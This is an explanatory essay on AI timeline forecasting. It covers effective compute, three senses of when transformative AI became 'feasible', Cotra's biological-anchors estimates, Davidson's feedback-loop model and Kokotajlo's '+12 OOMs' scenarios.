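# Did transformative AI become feasible in a particular year? Effective compute and the choice of start date

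## What it would mean for transformative AI to have become feasible in a given year

Forecasters of artificial intelligence often measure progress in computing power. Developers train each generation of machine-learning systems with more of it, and researchers keep finding methods that get the same results from less. Many forecasters multiply these two trends into a single quantity, effective compute. Measuring progress on one scale makes it easy to claim that the methods of 2020 would have produced transformative AI if anyone had had enough computing power to run them. It is unclear why the year should be 2020, since neural networks also existed in 2012 and 1990, and the claim sounds about as plausible with either of those years.

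The two speakers may only seem to disagree, because people in this debate use "feasible" for at least three different situations. A year that is right for one situation can be wrong by decades for another.

### The terms and the basic condition

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, who built the best-known forecast of this kind, described the change in an interview with Filan (2021) as economic growth becoming ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. This definition specifies the effect but not the kind of software that produces it, so either one general program or many specialised ones could qualify. Cotra granted that this makes the target rather vague, and for modelling purposes narrowed it to a single trained model that would have the effect if people ran many copies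 of it everywhere. Some forecasters instead aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The puzzle about the year in which AI became feasible is the same for both targets.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that hardware physically performs to train a model, while speed is measured in FLOP per second. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* A training run twelve orders of magnitude larger would take a trillion times as much compute.

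Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. It can also be measured by how much more capable a model becomes with a fixed amount of training compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates it both ways. Effective compute uses the first measure, multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms since a reference year. In a report on the speed of AI development for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra also worked, Tom Davidson gives the example that one FLOP used with 2025 software may be worth ten used with 2020 software.

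The price of training a model is a poor guide to algorithmic progress because it also reflects cheaper hardware. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that OpenAI paid about $43,000 in 2019 to train GPT-2, an early language model, and that a model with a higher score on the same set of 22 evaluations can now be trained for about $73. Better methods and better chips both contributed to this roughly 600-fold fall over seven years.

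The last term is the compute requirement: the training compute that transformative AI would need if developers built it with the algorithms of the reference year. The basic condition is then

C(t) × A(t) ≥ R

where C(t) is the physical compute that a developer can put into one training run in year t, A(t) is the efficiency multiplier since the reference year, and R is the compute requirement. In the reference year itself A equals 1. For earlier years it is below 1, since older methods get less out of each operation. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in machine learning, uses nearly the same inequality in its own forecasting model, with C split into dollars invested and FLOP per dollar. Its model draws the uncertain quantities at random many times over, and the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of draws in which the product exceeds the requirement.

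As an example with invented numbers, suppose that R is 10^30 FLOP, with 2020 as the reference year. Suppose also that the largest run anyone could pay for in 2020 was 10^24 FLOP, that this limit grows tenfold every two years, and that algorithms become ten times more efficient every four years.

| Year | Physical compute C | Multiplier A | Effective compute C × A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10^24 | 1 | 10^24 |
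| 2024 | 10^26 | 10 | 10^27 |
| 2028 | 10^28 | 100 | 10^30 |

The product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency reaches the required 10^30 FLOP in 2028. Without better algorithms, physical compute alone would not reach 10^30 FLOP until 2032, so algorithmic progress brings the date forward by four years. Equivalently, algorithms are a hundred times more efficient by 2028, so the run needs only 10^28 physical FLOP, which is the amount a developer can buy that year.

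Effective compute in this example grows by three orders of magnitude every four years, so each extra order of magnitude in R delays the date by sixteen months. R is poorly known. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) puts the median for R anywhere from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP for one family of assumptions. At the example's growth rate, that range alone moves the date by more than nine years.

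The inequality rests on two substantial assumptions. The first is that R is finite, meaning that the methods of the reference year would reach transformative AI at some scale instead of levelling off below it. The second is that a single multiplier A holds at every scale, so that a method which cuts the compute needed for a small run by a factor of ten does the same for a run a billion times larger. Most of the serious disagreement over feasibility dates is ultimately about one of these assumptions.

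### Three senses of "feasible"

The weakest sense is feasibility in principle. Transformative AI was feasible in principle in a given year if some finite amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to create it with that year's methods. This holds even if nobody could have built the computer, or if the computer would have used more energy than the world produces.

Davidson's framework assumes that AGI was feasible in principle in 2020, meaning that some amount of compute would have been enough to train it if experts at the time had had roughly two to five years to experiment with the new hardware and design the training run. "The methods of 2020" therefore include both the code that existed then and whatever competent people would have worked out fairly quickly once they had the hardware. This allowance seems reasonable, since no laboratory can plan a run a trillion times larger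 than its last one without some trial and error. But it makes the claim partly about researchers, and the longer the allowance, the less the result depends on the original algorithms.

Feasibility in principle may also be too easy to satisfy. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) treats it as obvious that enough compute would produce transformative AI, citing theorems that neural networks can approximate any function and the possibility of searching through network designs until one works. The theorems show only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it. The search is the stronger argument, but an unlimited search would not need the methods of 2020 in particular. Kokotajlo therefore asks about a "large but not too large" amount of compute, which the essay sets at 10^35 FLOP. Such a limit makes an almost trivially true claim open to dispute, although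 someone has to choose the limit.

A stricter sense of feasibility is affordability, meaning that someone could have paid for the compute needed to build transformative AI with the methods of the given year. The の condition C(t) × A(t) ≥ R tests for this. Cotra's forecast also uses this sense, treating the year when the training run becomes affordable as a proxy for the year when transformative AI arrives.

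These two senses can be far apart. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, by Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson, prices the same training run of 10^26 FLOP on hardware from three different years, setting aside algorithms and data. On ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer that the United States Army acquired in 1946, the run would have cost about 9 × 10^21 of today's dollars, or some 70 million times the current annual output of the world economy. It would have cost about $12 billion on the largest supercomputer of 2012, and it costs about $105 million on rented chips in 2026.

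The middle figure also shows that affordability depends on who is paying. Brown and Fogelson point out that a state or one of the largest companies could in theory have found $12 billion in 2012, while the university group in Toronto that was then training AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network, could not. A forecaster who dates affordability by what a government might spend in an emergency will get an earlier year than one who goes by what companies have been willing to spend so far.

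Practical feasibility, the strictest of the three, requires that people had the compute and also the data, engineering and knowledge to use it. None of the last three appears in the inequality. Davidson lists data and training environments among the things the framework leaves out, and Cotra told Filan that they could hold back transformative AI even after the compute became affordable and researchers knew how to train the model.

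In the invented example, the same history supports three dates. Transformative AI was feasible in principle by 2020 at the latest, because R was finite by assumption. It became affordable in 2028. If collecting the right data and making the training run work took another three years, it became practically feasible in 2031. Two people could therefore agree on every fact in the example and still give dates as different as 2020 and 2031.

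### A case where the outcome is known

Nobody can yet check such dates for transformative AI, but GPT-2 offers a small-scale parallel. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight asks why GPT-2 did not appear in 2005. Training it took roughly 10^21 FLOP. By November 2005, BlueGene/L, a supercomputer that IBM built for an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, could perform 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At full speed, it would have needed about 41 days to train GPT-2. At a quarter of full speed, the rate MIT FutureTech assumes for the supercomputer of 2012, it would have needed about five and a half months, which a determined owner could still have managed.

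Hardware capable of 10^21 FLOP therefore existed in 2005, fourteen years before GPT-2. But training GPT-2 in 2005 would have taken more than 10^21 FLOP, because that figure assumes the methods of 2019. Researchers in 2005 did not have the transformer (the network design behind GPT-2 and its successors) or several training techniques that are now routine, so A(2005) is below 1 with 2019 as the reference year. How much more compute they would have needed is unclear, so we can say only that GPT-2 became affordable, in the sense above, sometime after 2005.

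The date in principle could be much earlier. Jeffrey Elman proposed in 1990 that recurrent neural networks, which read a text one item at a time, could learn to predict the next item. If a large enough network of this type could have matched GPT-2, then GPT-2 was feasible in principle by 1990. That depends on whether such networks keep improving with size or stop before reaching GPT-2's level, in which case no amount of hardware would have been enough. Nobody has run Elman's method at the scales needed to find out.

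As for practical feasibility, one of Dynomight's readers doubted that anyone in 2005 could have gathered the 40 gigabytes of text used to train GPT-2. Dynomight's own explanation is that nobody knew a language model was worth trying to build. Researchers in 2000 could not have said what a good one would take to build or how good it might be. Dynomight imagines a future civilisation that has lost all knowledge of language models except one sentence, which says that 10^21 FLOP and a great deal of text will produce a useful one. Dynomight guesses that this civilisation would build one on less advanced hardware than we had when we built ours. The guess is plausible, and it means that "knowledge" in the practical sense has to include knowing that success is possible.

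The case also exposes a weakness in holding methods fixed while adding compute, because methods come partly from compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two recent language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute researchers used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* suggests that hardware might drive algorithms because some methods only work well at large scale and because testing candidate methods itself takes a lot of compute. If that is right, researchers in 1990 with unlimited computers would soon have moved beyond the algorithms of 1990. A claim about "the methods of 1990" therefore needs to specify whether researchers in the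 scenario can keep inventing new methods, and for how many years.

### The positions and the open questions

Cotra takes the view that a date can be calculated by estimating how much compute transformative AI would require with the algorithms of 2020, projecting compute and efficiency forward, and finding when they meet that requirement. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms of this method but still thinks it useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

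Kokotajlo puts a 90% probability on the view that existing methods already sufficed in 2020, given a large but bounded amount of compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the main statement of the view that such dates are arbitrary, rejects deriving them from biological quantities. It opens with an imagined dialogue in which the roboticist Hans Moravec projects strong AI for about 2010. Moravec's 1988 book actually made a projection about hardware, that a $10 million supercomputer would have humanlike computing power before 2010. More recently, Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the size of algorithmic progress depends strongly on how much compute one uses and which older method one compares against. This is a problem for any forecast that needs A to be a single number.

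Which of them is right depends largely on questions that evidence can at least partly settle. One is whether the forecast date moves when a forecaster takes 2012 instead of 2020 as the reference year. Another is whether older algorithms could have matched newer ones with more compute, or would have stopped improving first. A third is how fast algorithms have improved, and how far revised estimates of that speed have shifted the forecasts. The remaining question is what a feasibility date is useful for, once it is clear which of the three senses the person offering it means.

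## The view that a date can be calculated from effective compute

Forecasters tried to calculate a date for human-level AI before the idea of effective compute existed. Their early calculations considered only hardware. They estimated how fast the brain computes, extended the trend in computer prices, and looked for the year in which a machine of that speed would be affordable.

### Dates from hardware alone

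Hans Moravec made a well-known calculation of this kind in *Mind Children* (1988). He scaled up from the retina, a part of the nervous system that researchers understood comparatively well, and estimated that the whole brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He projected that if the price of computing kept falling at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

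The futurist Ray Kurzweil used a much higher figure, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He nevertheless expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023, seven years before Moravec's date for a personal computer 2,000 times slower. His date was earlier because he thought the fall in prices was itself speeding up.

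Hardware as fast as the brain could arrive before AI does, and Kurzweil gave a separate date for each. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that in about 2000 both Kurzweil and the researcher Shane Legg expected AGI in the late 2020s. Moravec's prediction is more disputed. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky treats Moravec's date for the supercomputer, 2010, as a date for strong AI. In the book itself, Moravec uses the heading of the relevant section to predict human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028. In another passage he describes a robot that will work alongside people in half a century, with far better reasoning than a human and roughly human perception and movement. These passages imply AI in 2010 only if AI arrives as soon as any machine matches the brain's speed. Moravec does not seem to have held that premise, and in later work he treated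 cheap hardware as something researchers needed before they could properly begin.

Moravec's forecast was quite good as a forecast of hardware. In 2005, BlueGene/L, the supercomputer in the GPT-2 example, already ran at 28 times 10^13 operations per second, though it cost far more than $10 million. But the machine did not produce anything like a human mind, and a forecaster who looked only at its speed would have had trouble explaining why.

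Part of the explanation is that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Scott Alexander illustrates the gap in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* with a Japanese supercomputer that performs 10^17 FLOP per second. If a human-level model needed 10^16 FLOP per second to run, this machine could run ten at once. But training one might require 10^30 FLOP, which would take the same machine about 300,000 years.

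The hardware method also leaves out the computation saved by better algorithms. It bases its requirement on the brain's speed, which doesn't change, so the requirement is the same in 1988 as in 2020.

### How much compute a transformative model would need

Cotra's 2020 report tries to supply both missing pieces. According to Epoch AI's summary, the report's model treats compute as the main bottleneck on AI progress, and most of the work goes into estimating the compute requirement.

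Cotra began with an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, that the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Multiplying the brain's roughly 10^15 synapses by about one signal per second and roughly one FLOP per signal gives the middle of the range, 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16.

This factor of ten depends on the reference year because it compares the network designs of 2020 with the brain. A forecaster in 1980 would have needed a different and presumably much larger factor. Cotra had two kinds of evidence for the factor of ten. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had compared human technology with its natural counterparts and found that human designs typically use ten to a thousand times as much energy. Cotra also compared existing models with animals. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system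 that plays the video game StarCraft, runs on about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and Cotra judged the two about equally sophisticated. Alexander asks in Astral Codex Ten what a bee and a StarCraft player are supposed to be equally impressive at. That is a fair question, and the factor of ten is best read as a guess with a wide margin, which is how Cotra treated it.

The next step converts the cost of running the model into the cost of training it. Cotra used the formula

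training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, meaning the stretch of its operation that corresponds to one second of a person's thinking. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. K × P^α is the number of training examples that a model with P parameters needs, and H is the length of one example in subjective seconds.

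F is 10^16 FLOP per second. To find P, the number of parameters, Cotra observed that typical networks use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and that a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second. Dividing F by the product of these gives between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra's central value was 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. Cotra put the exponent α at about 0.8, based on experiments with existing models, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need roughly 10^13 examples.

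Multiplying the central values gives 10^29 FLOP for every second of H. Cotra used full probability distributions instead, which give a central estimate nearer to 10^30.

That leaves H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length and names as the largest source of uncertainty. It is the time a model has to act before it gets one meaningful piece of feedback. A language model learns whether it predicted the next word correctly almost at once, so its horizon is about a second. Someone learning to found companies might wait ten years to find out how the first attempt went. Cotra considers every value from one second to several years plausible, and divides the range into three:

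- short horizons, from one second to about 17 minutes
- medium horizons, from there to about 12 days
- long horizons, from there to about 32 years

Each range is a thousand times longer than the one before, so the requirement rises by three orders of magnitude from one range to the next. Together, the ranges produce medians from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

There are reasons to expect either a short or a long horizon. Short horizons seem to be enough for much useful work, such as customer service, where the right reply usually depends on the last few sentences. Several researchers also told Cotra that learning to predict what happens next might take up most of the training compute. But a transformative model may need to be able to learn new skills quickly. Natural selection produced that ability in humans by testing it over whole generations, and if there is no shortcut, training might have to do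 something similar.

### Lifetime and genome

Cotra added three estimates that use biology differently. The lifetime anchor requires the least compute. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, has performed 10^24 FLOP by the time a person is fully productive. This was only about ten times the compute used for AlphaStar. Cotra raised the central estimate a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP, because machine-learning models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes.

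Even the higher figure seemed too low to Cotra. If it were right, there would be a good chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model for $30 million to $1 billion. Many companies had the money and an obvious motive, but none had done it.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. The rationale is that evolution searched through genomes, which are much smaller than the brains they grow into, rather than through all possible brains, and perhaps researchers could do the same. With horizons of one to 32 years, this comes to about 10^33 FLOP.

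Cotra checked the idea against the mouse, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If genome size determined the cost of training, about $2 million should have been enough to train a model with a tenth of a mouse brain's computing power to learn a new video game as quickly as a person. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way and had not come close. Cotra took this as substantial evidence against the anchor, but still gave it some weight as a rough guide to how much long-horizon training a more ordinary network might need.

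### The evolution anchor

The most expensive estimate supposes that training a transformative model would take as much computation as natural selection needed to produce humans. Cotra counted the activity of every nervous system since the first animals with neurons, about 10^16 seconds ago. Tiny animals dominate the total. Something like 10^21 nematode worms are alive at any time, each performing perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, which makes 10^25 together. Seven billion human brains add up to slightly less than that, and for nearly all of the period there were no humans. The calculation is therefore

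10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP.

Critics have argued that this number is too low because it covers only nervous systems and leaves out the environment in which they evolved. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects these criticisms and the corrections they imply, which differ enormously in size. Nuño Sempere estimates that simulating an environment would take more than 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and possibly more than 4 × 10^29, which is negligible next to 10^41. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10^60. Ege Erdil got 10^45 by converting the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun into computation at the greatest efficiency that physics allows.

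Ahuja and Schmidt redid Erdil's calculation with lower efficiencies. If living things turned energy into computation as efficiently as the human brain does, the total would be about 6 × 10^40 FLOP. At the efficiency of the whole human body, it would be about 2 × 10^40. They prefer the lower figure but still consider it an upper limit, because most organisms compute less efficiently than humans do. This estimate from sunlight differs by only a factor of five from the one based on worms, which is mildly reassuring, although an upper limit cannot confirm a central estimate.

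Erdil also objects that we could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. If intelligence never evolves on most planets with animals, Earth was lucky, and repeating the process might take many attempts. Ahuja and Schmidt put the possible correction at up to six orders of magnitude.

However, nothing pushed evolution to work quickly or save computation. Cotra points out that population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, and were probably far larger than the search required. Survival was also a noisy test of ability, whereas researchers can test directly for the behaviour they want. The most persuasive evidence is AlphaStar, whose training used less computation than the world's nervous systems perform in one second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like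 animals, but it played StarCraft extremely well.

The figure of 10^41 is meant to limit how pessimistic a forecaster can reasonably be. Hardly anyone believes it is the most likely requirement, and changing it by a factor of ten would barely affect the median date. Cotra gave a 90% probability that this much compute or less would have been enough with the methods of 2020. She would not dispute a reader's view that 75% was more reasonable, but she did not see how anyone could defend 50% or less.

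### Combining the estimates

Cotra weighted each estimate by the probability that it describes the least compute-intensive way to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. The central values in the table for the three horizon lengths are 10^30 multiplied by the middle of each range.

| Basis of the estimate | Central requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
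| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 to 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^34 to 10^35 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 to 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

The cumulative weight passes 50% in the middle of the medium-horizon row, so the median requirement is close to 10^35 FLOP. The last row covers the possibility that no realistic amount of compute would have been enough, either because 2020 training methods would stop yielding progress or because the brain is much more powerful than we think.

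Before combining the distributions, Cotra cut off their lower ends. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP without having a transformative effect, so the requirement could not be below that. Between 10^23 and 10^27, Cotra reduced the probability gradually, reasoning that companies would probably have paid for runs of that size if they had expected a transformative result. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one. The correction was sensible, but it depends on how much one trusts companies to notice an opportunity, and GPT-2 was not trained until years after the hardware for it existed.

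The weights are judgements, and Cotra described them as more debatable than the 90%. Someone who trusts short horizons more can double the weight in that row and get a considerably earlier date without disputing any other number.

### From a requirement to a date

To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra forecast how much effective compute the largest training run could use in each later year. According to Astral Codex Ten, a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years. Cotra expected spending on the largest run to rise from about $1 million to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of a large country's GDP. The forecast also assumed that the compute algorithms need would halve every two to three years, but algorithms later turned out to improve faster than that.

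The following table shows a simplified version of the calculation that is easy to do by hand. It uses these rates, with compute needs halving every three years, and bases the spending limit on American GDP, which was about $21 trillion in 2020 and is assumed to grow 3% a year.

| Year | Spending on the largest run | Physical compute (FLOP) | Algorithmic multiplier | Effective compute (2020 FLOP) |
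|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 3 | 10^27 |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 9 × 10^27 | 10 | 9 × 10^28 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 5 × 10^30 | 100 | 5 × 10^32 |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 2 × 10^32 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^35 |

Effective compute passes the median requirement of 10^35 in about 2049. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every two years instead of every three, the date moves to around 2044. Cotra's own calculation gave a slightly later date, mainly because the full model assumes that improvements in hardware and algorithms eventually level off.

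The full model gave a 10% probability that a transformative training run would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The probability rises slowly in the second half of the century because spending has reached its limit by then and some of the remaining possibilities require more compute than anyone could ever buy.

These are probabilities of affordability. To estimate when transformative AI would arrive, Cotra weighed possible delays against the chance that someone would find a cheaper method. That balance changes over time, according to a passage of the report that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. The model probably overestimates the chance of transformative AI for 2025, since a few years is too short to build everything else transformative AI needs, and probably underestimates it for 2075, since researchers would have had half a century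 to find a different route. Cotra thought the two errors roughly cancelled out around the median, which she rounded to 2050.

The calculated date depends on the inputs. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander changed several: he gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and less to the genome, lowered the spending limit tenfold, and assumed slower economic growth, slower progress in hardware and faster progress in algorithms. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes pull in opposite directions, so the median's apparent stability is partly a result of errors cancelling. Cotra also chose sets of inputs that all leaned the same way. The median fell to 2040 with the aggressive set and rose to 2080 or later with the conservative one.

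In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a critical dialogue by Yudkowsky, a fictional character named OpenPhil says that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050. The line is not evidence of what Cotra argued, but if true, it would be a strong reply to anyone who thinks the choice of 2020 drives the result. Karnofsky, by contrast, writes that he and Cotra could not sensibly have made a similar estimate in 1990, because people did not have enough information at the time.

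### When AI speeds up its own development

In Cotra's model, prices and algorithms improve by a set amount each year, regardless of how capable AI has become. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy replaces this assumption with a feedback loop, in which partly capable AI does some of the research that leads to more capable AI.

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, and Davidson's model calculates each of these from its causes. Research improves software and hardware with diminishing returns, so each improvement takes more effort than the last. Humans do all the research at first. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in research and in the wider economy, which increases both the amount of research and the money available for training, although the tasks that AI still cannot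 do limit these increases.

Davidson measures the last stretch before AGI from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess is that crossing it requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute. In the detailed model, this takes about 12 years with human effort alone, but the loop, in which AI contributes to research and economic growth, shortens it to about five. When Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, the median was about three years. A tenth of the runs took less than ten months, and another tenth took more than 12 years.

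Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 in Cotra's model, even though both used the same distribution for the compute requirement. The feedback loop explains only part of the ten-year difference. Davidson also allowed companies to spend more on the largest training run, and included the possibility that a very large number of copies of a weaker model could automate all the tasks sooner than a single stronger one.

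So two people can agree on both what the methods of 2020 could have achieved and how much compute that would have taken, yet disagree by a decade about when anyone will be able to afford that compute. Later forecasters kept this structure. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Epoch AI's GATE model also takes its training requirement from Cotra's method and adds the automation of research.

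Davidson's model inherits Cotra's central assumption. It represents every improvement in algorithms as a reduction in the compute needed, so it excludes the discovery of a method that can do things the old one could not at any scale. It also assumes that capabilities improve smoothly with research effort, and leaves out the time it takes to put a new system to use.

### Why 2020 need not be a special year

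The 2020 in "2020 FLOP" works much like the 2020 in "2020 dollars". An economist can report a country's output for 1950 and 2050 in 2020 dollars without thinking that 2020 prices were uniquely correct. Some year has to serve as the unit, and a recent one is convenient because we know most about it. Similarly, a forecaster with good enough data could restate Cotra's requirement in 2012 FLOP, by making it larger and adjusting the multiplier to match, without changing the forecast date. The approach therefore doesn't depend on the claim that something changed in 2020 which made transformative AI possible, though people often read it that way.

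Economists can convert dollars from one year to another because they have records of prices in both. The defence likewise depends on a reliable conversion rate between the algorithms of 2012 and those of 2020 to restate the requirement. That rate would have to hold for training runs vastly larger than anyone had carried out in either year.

A second strength is that the method gives a probability for every year, even though the compute requirement is extremely uncertain. Estimates of the requirement run from 10^24 FLOP for an unadjusted human lifetime to 10^41 for evolution, a factor of a hundred quadrillion. Alexander was uneasy that four of Cotra's six estimates still gave dates within twenty years of 2050, close to the median of 2052 on the forecasting site Metaculus. Some of the agreement arises because, when effective compute grows by a factor of several thousand per decade, even a very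 large disagreement about the requirement becomes a modest one about the date. In the simplified table, the short-horizon and long-horizon estimates differ by a factor of a million, but their dates differ by only about 22 years. The narrow range is therefore little evidence that the estimates are good, but a forecaster can be wrong about the requirement by a factor of a hundred and still miss the date by less than a decade.

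The argument's comparison with the brain is also disputed, and Yudkowsky rejects it outright. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky responds by considering what would make a resource worth measuring against the brain. Electrical power is a poor candidate, although one could in principle forecast AI from the brain's consumption of about 20 watts. Karnofsky would take such a forecast seriously if AI improved steadily with the power it used, if it had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's consumption, and if no better measure were available. Karnofsky thinks computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. This reasonably answers the charge that the brain comparison is meaningless, although it relies partly on the same loose comparisons with insects that Alexander found puzzling.

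Another advantage of the method is that one of its assumptions can be wrong while the others hold. When Astral Codex Ten returned to the report in 2026, the report's headline date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible, but most of the assumptions that critics had originally attacked had held up. If the report had given only the year 2050, readers would have had no way to find out why it was wrong.

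The most important argument for the approach is that it gives a soft upper bound on the date. Cotra's report describes one expensive route to transformative AI, enlarging the networks of 2020, and estimates when someone could afford it. Cotra did not assume that anyone would take this route, and if researchers find a cheaper one, they will build transformative AI earlier. The bound is soft because a lack of data or a halt in research could still cause delay. This argument is the main reason Karnofsky values the method.

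An upper bound of this kind holds only if the compute-intensive method it assumes would work. Yudkowsky called that assumption tentative and probably false. He suspects that a GPT-style network enlarged to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky does not expect the exact GPT design to work either, but he thinks that something not too far off would be a strong contender, and he calls a slightly modified version of the assumption tentative and probably true.

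## The view that existing methods already sufficed, given enough compute

Daniel Kokotajlo thought Cotra had been too cautious about how far the methods of 2020 would have scaled. He spent months studying Cotra's report and changing the inputs in its spreadsheet to values he considered more plausible, and found that some of their disagreements hardly affected the date. For example, if the price of computing started falling at its older, faster rate again, the median would only move from a little after 2050 to about 2045. The probability that 10^35 FLOP would have been enough mattered far more.

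### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (OOMs are orders of magnitude) presents that probability through a story. In 2016 a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer in the world a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. DeepMind and OpenAI can then use 10^35 FLOP, compared with the roughly 10^23 each that they actually used to train AlphaStar and GPT-3.

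Kokotajlo asks what people could build with this much compute, and how likely it is that some of it would be transformative by the end of 2020. Forecasters more often start from an imagined system and ask how much compute it needs. One reader of the essay pointed out that forecasters who do this tacitly assume the imagined system would be a sensible use of so much compute. Starting with a fixed amount of compute makes it easier to notice better uses for it.

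Kokotajlo proposes five:

| Project | What researchers would build | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | AlphaStar at the size of a human brain, playing 30,000 video games | 10^34 |
| Amp(GPT-7) | A language model with 10^17 parameters, whose copies work together in large organisations | 10^34 to train, 10^35 for later selection |
| Crystal Nights | Evolution in a virtual world | 10^35 |
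| Skunkworks | Automated engineering by simulation | no total given |
| Neuromorph | Simulated brains, improved over many generations | 10^35 |

OmegaStar is ten million times larger than AlphaStar. Kokotajlo assumes that a larger network needs no more practice than a smaller one to play equally well, so 10^30 FLOP would be enough to train it on StarCraft. Training it on thirty thousand games at 10^30 FLOP each would take 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which he rounds down. The rest of the compute goes to predicting text and video and to chatting with billions of people.

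The assumption about practice is a little optimistic if OmegaStar is to make full use of its size. By Cotra's formula, a network ten million times larger needs about 400,000 times as much data, but the games provide only 30,000 times as much. Making up the difference would require about 4 × 10^35 FLOP in total, which is more than the assumed compute, but not by enough to matter in an argument about twelve orders of magnitude.

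Amp(GPT-7) begins with a model almost a million times the size of GPT-3, trained for almost a million times as long. People would then write a library of functions for it, such as splitting a vague question into specific ones or checking an article's claims, and combine them into "bureaucracies" in which one call to the model passes work to other calls. Researchers would run 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, copy the most successful, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.

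Kokotajlo estimated that the selection stage would take 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP, but a reader found two errors in the calculation. It used the compute per parameter needed to train a model, which is three times what is needed to run one, and it assumed that each call would process only one token (a word or part of a word). If the average call processed a thousand tokens, the corrected total would be about 5 × 10^37 FLOP. The selection stage would then have to be several hundred times smaller to fit the original estimate, but the compute needed to train GPT-7 itself would not change.

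The Crystal Nights project would repeat evolution, which Cotra estimated would take 10^41 FLOP. It would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo suggests improving efficiency by starting with large-brained land animals instead of worms, reducing how much food big brains need, and breeding directly for intelligence.

Skunkworks extends a technique that engineers already use. They designed antennas for a NASA spacecraft by evolutionary search, and a pair of these reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a contractor's conventionally designed pair. Kokotajlo imagines simulations with a million times more detail, testing a thousand variants of a design in each of a thousand generations, which multiplies to the full factor of a trillion. A reader with experience in aerospace replied that engineers often lack the measurements that a good simulation needs, such as data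 on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity. Kokotajlo largely agreed that this could undermine the project.

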